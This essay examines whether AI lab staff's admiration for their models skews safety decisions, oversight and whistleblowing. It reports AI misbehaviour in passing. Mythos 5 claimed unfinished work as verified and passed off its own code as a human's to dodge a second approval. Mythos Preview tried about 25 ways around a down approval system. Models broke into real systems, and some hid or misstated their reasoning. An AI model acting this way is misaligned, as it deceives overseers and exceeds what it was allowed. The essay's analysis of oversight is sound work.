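All the biases METR suspected would make Opus 4.6 look less capable than it was. Employees in awe of Claude should have made the opposite mistake and judged it as good as a colleague too soon, which would have given Anthropic more warnings and more reason for caution. People do sometimes overrate AI this way. METR doubts that anyone can judge AI's effect on their own work well, partly because of its earlier trials with programmers. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20%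 faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

The effect of affection is harder to predict. An employee who is fond of Claude might not want it to face tighter restrictions, but might also enjoy ranking it alongside human colleagues. Other explanations don't involve attachment to the model. Staff who wanted the release to go ahead had a reason to choose the lowest box, and researchers who are proud of their profession may be slow to believe that software can replace even a junior member of it. The eleven may also have been right. In their comments, participants complained that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, so they don't seem to have revered it.

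Anthropic had also deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure in this survey, whereas earlier ones had concentrated on the heaviest users. It argued that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people can't judge a model well without using it a lot. Respondents estimated on average that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 152%, a smaller gain than in the earlier surveys. The new respondents knew the model less well, but if heavy users are the most impressed by Claude, they were also less in awe of it.

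The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision. They had a report from the testing teams and a critique of it by another internal team, but Anthropic had not set in advance how many alarms would change the outcome. It would have expected "many" from a model that had crossed the threshold, so even the original five might not have been enough. With a rule this loose, what the decision-makers would prefer to believe about the model or the launch date could influence their decision.

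Their conclusion was probably right. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, though it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The decision also mattered less than it might have, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it was keeping the model from pursuing goals of its own, and the company chose to publish a report on that anyway. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development.

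### How Anthropic judged later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of one within three months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports these answers unrevised because the company did not hold follow-up conversations this time. It says such conversations would probably have lowered the numbers, but does not mention that talking to the other thirteen people might have raised them.

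The share of staff raising an alarm hardly changed, from 31% for Opus 4.6 to 28% for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considered the new model far more capable. The samples are too small and too different to prove much, but they show no sign of growing awe among staff.

By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold. Under the third version of its policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or fit two years of AI progress into one. The survey became supporting evidence, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main judgement by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for that judgement. According to thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic soon published a longer survey about Mythos Preview. Most respondents still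 didn't expect it to replace an entry-level researcher, but they thought it had almost an even chance of handling vague week-long tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gives most weight to staff's daily experience with the model. To support this, the company examined 886 uses of Mythos 5 by its own staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Once it tried to attribute its own code to a human so that the change would need one approval instead of two. A company that revered its model too much to criticize it would be unlikely to publish these failures. But they also supported Anthropic's argument, since the company was looking for places where Mythos 5 fell short of a human researcher. Like the first survey, the exercise was better at finding evidence that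 a model hadn't crossed the line than evidence that it had.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 added a test built from real faults that its engineers had diagnosed. A model able to replace them should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. METR also tested the model and tentatively agreed that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. But daily experience was still the biggest factor. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey in detail because it had questions, options and a count. An outsider would find it much harder to detect a bias, whether from reverence or anything else, in one officer's overall impression.

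### GPT-4o and its users

The clearest case of attachment affecting a release comes from OpenAI, but the people attached to the model were mostly its users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before launch. They had worried more about its tone than about flattery itself, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. The company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than its testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

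Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that November that users of the new version had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the model's tone thought it was too sycophantic and said so, but managers gave more weight to the user figures and released it anyway. Nothing in either account suggests that those managers revered GPT-4o. They trusted a measure of what customers liked, which also measured commercial success.

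Users' affection influenced the model even earlier, during training. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The model, trained partly on approval, then did well in a trial that measured approval, so the trial could not have caught the flattery.

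In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were distraught, and some described the loss as a bereavement. About a day later Sam Altman promised to bring the old model back for paying subscribers. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that abruptly removing models they relied on had been a mistake. Users' attachment therefore led OpenAI to restore a model that, by the company's own measurements, gave sycophantic replies more than twice as often as its replacement.

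Some users also had practical reasons to want GPT-4o, such as work that depended on it, and OpenAI had a financial reason to please its subscribers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users, probably still several hundred thousand people, were choosing it each day. By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicides and delusions.

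Staff seem to have felt very differently. OpenAI's leaders had been ready to remove GPT-4o overnight and were surprised that anyone minded. In late 2025 roon, the OpenAI employee who later accused Anthropic of worshipping Claude, publicly hoped that GPT-4o would die soon because it wasn't aligned well enough. A lab can evidently give in to reverence for a model that its own staff don't share, if enough of its customers feel it. Anthropic is more exposed to this pressure than it may appear, since it also sells subscriptions to people who like Claude's character.

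### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against the idea that awe makes staff rush a release. Anthropic described the model as a "striking leap" over earlier ones. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public and gave it to a few organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The company stressed that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

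Anthropic also checked Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Early signs of the model's ability had made the company worry that the model might damage Anthropic's own systems.

Restricting a model can also be good business. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell gets a lot of attention, and the partners included potential large customers. The restriction was also brief. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which is based on a model slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, with added filters that pass requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model. Still, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model and used the time to build protections, which is roughly what people who want a lab to take danger seriously ask for.

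Anthropic thought nearly as highly of Mythos Preview's character as of its ability. It called the model its best-aligned yet by almost every available measure, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Admiration for a model's character is more dangerous than admiration for its ability, because it gives staff a reason to check less. But Anthropic also warned that the model's rare bad actions could be very serious, and it published examples. thezvi describes one in which a user asked Mythos Preview to move some code while the system that approves its commands was down. The model tried about 25 ways around the block, over some 70 exchanges, before anyone caught it. thezvi thought that some of the published incidents would obviously get a human employee fired.

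### The break-ins of 2026

That summer Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In one incident Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

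Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. People who were fond of Claude could have excused it, since the models had been told that nothing was real and a human mistake, which Anthropic admitted, had let them out. A company that deferred to Claude's moral judgement would probably have been more lenient. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which did not include a separate incident reported by British government testers.

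The decision to disclose the incidents is weaker evidence of candour than the verdict on them. The owners of the affected systems might have found out anyway, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that kept quiet would have looked worse when the incidents came to light.

The break-ins also led Anthropic to raise its official rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from "very low" in June to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. This doesn't show that fondness for Claude skewed the earlier rating. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so they don't prove that "very low" was wrong, and the tests behind that rating could have missed this behaviour whatever the testers felt. Anthropic's reaction is better evidence of how it judges Claude, because it lowered its confidence in its own flagship within weeks.

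Despite the lower confidence, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1, about a month after the first disclosure. It considered the higher risk acceptable and said it saw fewer reckless actions from the new model, partly because of stronger controls on what the model could do. Anthropic had also been building two other internal models, which it has no plans to release. It hasn't made clear whether safety is the reason, so they are weak evidence either way.

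Another failure from the same period had less to do with how anyone regarded Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web considered this more serious than the higher risk rating. Even an employee who distrusted Claude could have assumed that the filters were on, but regular checks would have exposed the gap sooner.

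### Doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, many people at the two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, no longer believed their newest models could be made safe to sell. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

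These employees were awed by the models. Recent breakthroughs had "shocked" researchers, and an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The people who had seen the most impressive work were the ones who wanted to keep the models from the public. At least those at Anthropic had a financial reason to say nothing, because the company had listed on the stock market five days before the story appeared.

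Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands of people at the two companies, and some of the sources worked at neither. A reporter investigating safety fears will also hear more from frightened staff than from contented ones. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of a research team or most of it. Still, the story makes it hard to argue that reverence has silenced staff in general.

Several employees of frontier labs said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. This resembles Theranos, where faith in the device lasted longest among people who seldom saw it at work. But pressure from investors and competitors could also explain why executives and staff see the risks differently, without any devotion to a model. In public, some executives sound as worried as their staff. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's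 chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Both companies had an interest in sounding responsible, and neither made clear who would have the power to stop a release. Staff who have already concluded that a model is unsafe are not held back by their opinion of it.

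### When awe makes people careful

Awe at a model's abilities has made AI developers more cautious before. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. Safety frameworks are partly designed to encourage this caution, since they tie precautions to what a model can do. Someone who overrates a model's ability will ask for safeguards too early, which is wasteful but fairly safe, while someone who underrates it may approve it without enough safeguards, which was METR's concern about the Opus 4.6 survey.

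Admiration for a model's character, unlike admiration for its abilities alone, can make engineers less cautious. An engineer who thinks Claude is brilliant but untrustworthy has every reason to restrict it, while one who also trusts its character may see little need to. The November sources mostly held the first view. Anthropic's constitution encourages the second by describing Claude's character hopefully, though it also puts human oversight first.

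Awe can also make delay seem more harmful. If a model can solve problems that have been open for a century, every month without it means lost discoveries and perhaps lost lives, and a rival that releases first may gain a lead that matters far more than usual. A deeply impressed manager could therefore hurry a release for the same reason that a tester objects to it. Having approved earlier versions would add to this pressure, through the escalation of commitment that Staw described.

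Even the most careful decisions in this period mainly restricted outsiders. Anthropic staff could use Mythos Preview widely from February 24, after a day-long review, and six weeks later the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. The review was stricter than anything earlier models had faced, and employees are less likely than strangers to use a model for crime. But a model that misbehaves without being told to can do so inside a lab too. Some of the employees Mills describes were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

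## What changes when the admired model helps with its own oversight?

Claude helps with its own oversight, unlike the laptops in One Laptop per Child or the O-rings in NASA's shuttle. It writes most of Anthropic's code, looks for bugs in it and helps to judge how other Claude models behave. Staff who trust it too much could therefore overlook faults in the tests as well as in the model.

### How much of the work models do

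Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. New models start work before their public release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

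METR spent 11 weeks that autumn examining how much this speeds up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

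Models also work on their own safety tests. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software evaluating it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results. OpenAI announced the same month that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped its team debug the model's training and diagnose its test results.

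Some models act as judges. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. A judge, which cheema takes to be another model, scored from 1 to 10 how much Mythos 5.2's private suspicion that it was being tested had influenced its behavior. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

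Claude also comments on Anthropic's conclusions. The company's June 2026 system card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the case that misalignment risk is low. Claude's objections are useful because staff can check them, but its approval is much less useful, since a model that had deceived its testers would presumably approve too.

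In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself warns that models used widely inside AI labs could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. It expects the problem to get worse once AI can replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that developers then carefully consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may be approaching that point, although the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

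A company that deferred to Claude probably wouldn't have written that warning. But most of the engineers who approve Claude's work didn't write the policy, and they may still defer to Claude when they are busy.

### Accepting the model's answer

The best recent experiments suggest that people often accept wrong answers from AI, and that people who trust AI more accept them more often. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to get certain puzzles right and others wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing didn't remove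 the effect.

The participants weren't experts, and they couldn't test the chatbot's answer by running it, as an engineer can with code. Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI but didn't manipulate it, so some other trait of the participants who trusted AI more could explain why they followed the chatbot more.

A good assistant can make people careless even if they don't admire it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with the help of an AI tool. Recruiters with a better tool judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one, because they put in less effort. This is a problem for oversight at a lab because testers have more reason to relax with each new model.

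Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Human review of Claude may therefore add less as Claude improves, unless reviewers concentrate on what they still do better than Claude.

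Anthropic has data on when its researchers should follow Claude's advice. It picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If all these choices matter equally, a researcher would gain from always following Claude only if they were about to go off course more than about two-thirds of the time.

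Anthropic's figures on Claude's success also don't measure whether people are checking its work. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. Staff have also been correcting Claude less often for a year, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude's code works. Better models are probably the main reason, but staff who had stopped looking for mistakes would also make fewer corrections.

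Anthropic staff were still checking Claude's work, at least in the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like that of a talented junior who doesn't know what can go wrong. Another engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps. They had first used Maps only for unfamiliar routes, but now followed it on their daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options.

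Some staff worried about losing the ability to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. In a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published by Anthropic in January 2026, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others averaged 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. A few staff in the earlier survey deliberately did some tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

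Reverence could make all of this worse, but so could overwork. Engineers at Anthropic now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and a tired engineer may approve a change without reading it closely even if they think Claude is mediocre. To separate the two causes, a lab could plant faults in Claude's work and see whether admirers miss more of them than sceptics with the same workload and experience.

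### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

Claude's correct answers could also weaken oversight if they lead people to stop talking to each other. When Anthropic surveyed its staff and interviewed 53 of them, it found that employees were turning to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions. Another said Claude had made them 80% less dependent on their team, but they still took the crucial remaining questions to a person. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but admitted that the junior colleagues got better answers and learned faster with Claude.

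About half of those interviewed said their team worked together as before. The others may have overstated or understated the change, because their answers weren't anonymous and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The study is also old by AI standards, since staff were using Claude Opus 4 at the time.

More recent accounts suggest the same. In 2026, Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said her team had found working with agents "a lonely experience" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The company began holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and Fung considered both successful. Another employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, said that people at work used to rely on small favours from each other, each of which left "a little debt, a little mutual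 awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee thought each request to it was a lost chance to work with someone.

None of these people said they had raised fewer safety concerns. But a junior engineer who asks why a test keeps failing may be describing a fault in the model without knowing it. A senior colleague might recognise the fault, or remember hearing the same complaint from another team. If the engineer asks Claude instead and gets a quick fix, no colleague hears about the problem.

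Help from a machine can also change how people treat each other. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles towards each other and had to decide who would give way. Pairs with automatic steering didn't develop a habit of taking turns and rarely used the chance to communicate. The effect lasted after the researchers switched the automatic steering off. The experiment shows that a tool can remove people's reason to talk, although the driving task was very different from reporting a flaw.

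The larger danger is that everyone asks the same adviser. Suppose again that ten people notice a flaw and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, so the chance that at least one of them does is 89%. Now all ten first ask Claude whether the flaw is serious. For half of all flaws, Claude says yes, and each person's chance of reporting rises to 50%. For the other half, Claude reassures them, and the chance falls to 2%. Each person's average chance of reporting a flaw rises from 20% to 26%, but the chance that at least one person reports it falls from 89% to 59%, because all ten now tend to stay silent about the same flaws.

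Those figures are invented, and better advice would change them. Civil servants who doubted that a problem was serious were less likely to have reported it, so an adviser that took such doubts seriously could prompt reports that people would otherwise not have made. People may also ask Claude questions they would be embarrassed to ask a manager. The most important question is whether Claude tends to be wrong about the flaws that matter, and the obvious candidates are flaws in its own judgement.

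This can happen without anyone revering Claude. Staff in the study mostly gave practical reasons for turning to it, such as not wanting to take up a colleague's time. Moral deference would matter when staff ask Claude whether something is wrong.

### Hiring and performance reviews

roon's prediction that Claude would soon help with hiring and performance reviews is still a guess, because Anthropic does not seem to have said that Claude does either. The closest thing in its study of staff is one person who asks Claude for feedback on their work and leadership skills. That is voluntary, and very different from a rating that affects someone's pay. Employees still conduct the culture interviews.

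There is better evidence that labs will use models to watch their staff. In its July policy, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. OpenAI has already used a version of ChatGPT to look for employees who might have leaked information. Anthropic's plan could expose an executive who secretly altered a model's training, but an employee who wants to criticise Claude may hesitate if Claude is reading the logs for suspicious behaviour.

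If roon is right about hiring, a model might favour people who already use it. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations with a language model choosing the shortlist. Applicants who had used the same model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. A lab that used Claude to screen applicants this way could gradually fill up with Claude's heaviest users without anyone intending it.

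### A critic with no career to protect

Models can also find faults that people miss. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes invented bugs, but human reviewers working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer.

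The benefit depends on whether people keep checking carefully themselves. Suppose that Anthropic's engineers catch 60% of serious bugs alone and Claude catches a third of those they miss. Together they catch about 73%. If the engineers relax because Claude is checking too, and their own share drops to 40%, the total falls back to 60%. With any further drop, the company catches fewer bugs than it did without Claude. The one-third figure comes from bugs that Anthropic describes as its engineers' mistakes. Claude might do worse on code it wrote itself, since whatever led it to make a mistake could also make the mistake look right.

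Claude can do some safety research too. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

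A model is also free of most of the pressures that have silenced people at AI labs. Claude owns no shares, needs no job reference and won't lose friends by delaying a launch. Training can still make a model agreeable, as it did when GPT-4o began flattering users, so a manager who hopes to hear that a release is safe may get that answer. Claude also sometimes works against reviewers, as Mythos 5 did when it tried to pass off its own code as a human's.

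Reverence might even help when managers decide whether to take a report seriously, because managers in awe of Claude might listen to a warning from it that they would ignore from a junior tester. But they would be just as likely to believe Claude if it said the tester was wrong.

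## Which safeguards work when staff admire what they build?

A confidential hotline can help a tester who is afraid of a manager, but only if the tester has noticed a flaw. Suppose a lab's testers notice 40% of serious flaws and report half of those, and managers act on half of the reports. The lab then deals with 10% of its serious flaws. If a perfect hotline led testers to report everything they noticed, the figure would double to 20%. If managers also acted on every report, it would reach 40%, and it could rise further only if testers noticed more flaws.

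So far, companies and lawmakers have worked mainly on the reporting step.

### What the labs promise their staff

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on how staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously if they wish. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An officer who had approved a model and thought highly of it could have dismissed a report before anyone else read it. In the July 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic promises more than one possible recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

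Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models' dangers every three to six months. It also promises to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. More readers should catch more mistakes, but the gain may be small if they share a blind spot.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An "AI safety concern", such as dangerous behaviour by a model or a gap in testing, goes to the Compliance team. Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it. An intentional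 breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, but a concern that staff have thought too highly of a model without breaking any rule goes through the process with no deadline.

OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice in a company full of strong opinions. But Essilor's managers also meant well when they launched their failing lens, and an employee who admires the company's leaders will usually assume they reasoned soundly.

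According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from executives, and found no way for staff to appeal. Its main reservation about Anthropic's policy was that it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had not published its rules on other misconduct. A tester who thinks Claude subtly manipulates people might not be able to identify a promise that Anthropic has broken.

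AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how its reporting channel is used. Without regular figures, outsiders can't tell whether a channel solves problems or nobody trusts it.

### Outside ratings

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria. On a scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five scored above 1. All nine got zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work.

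The Institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so the scores partly measure secrecy. It also gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy allows staff to exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. The differences between the top three companies are too small to mean much.

The Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated critics worse than their policies suggest. Meta's policy scored fairly well, for example, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. A policy is therefore weak evidence of how safe people feel criticizing the company.

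The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey as a better measure, with at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its record of the nine companies' reporting cultures includes no such survey. The survey would help detect fear, but a lab whose staff admire their model and are content with it would pass easily, because people who see nothing wrong have no reason to fear speaking up.

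### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. The text published by FindLaw bars developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

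LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these protections are narrow. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents are protected when they warn of a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them to attack models. The warning must also concern a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A tester who has just found a strange behaviour can rarely show that it poses such a danger.

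The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the level at which the law's stricter duties begin. The employee can also sue for damages, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

SB 53 protects every employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk. This could help someone who reports that a system card omits a known danger. But the law exempts statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so it may not cover honest overconfidence.

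Lawmakers also removed a provision for outside auditors to check whether companies followed their own safety plans, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Those audits might have helped more with overconfidence. The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that disclosures could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes.

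Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out a gap in whistleblower laws that particularly affects safety staff. Finding faults is their job, so an employer could argue that their warnings were ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Shares make up about half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic, according to self-reported figures, but these laws don't explicitly cover lost shares. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the United States while they fight their case.

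The European Union protects more people. Its Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain that people can report straight to the authorities, and can go to the press if a report gets no proper response within three months. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox for further questions. The AI Office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

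The Directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, which excludes most people at a lab in San Francisco. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers dangers from models that a company uses only internally. This uncertainty could matter a lot, because Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their most powerful models in-house.

All these laws help people who already have doubts. Other safeguards bring in people who are less attached to the model, or make decisions depend less on anyone's opinion of it.

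### Reviewers with the power to publish

Some of the best evidence for independent review comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

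The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The auditors also had a financial reason to please the factories, whereas an admirer of Claude might misjudge it without one. A reviewer with no stake in a lab may still be awed by its models.

Anthropic has some good rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold it to its mission, must approve them. They can't reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reviewer could therefore expose an excuse that everyone inside the company had accepted, as METR did when it objected to the wording and counting of the Opus 4.6 survey.

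But Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. The review also starts only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and sent it to the board. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have them finish before the board's review in future. Until then, a critical review may come too late to prevent the release it criticises, though it may make the company more careful next time.

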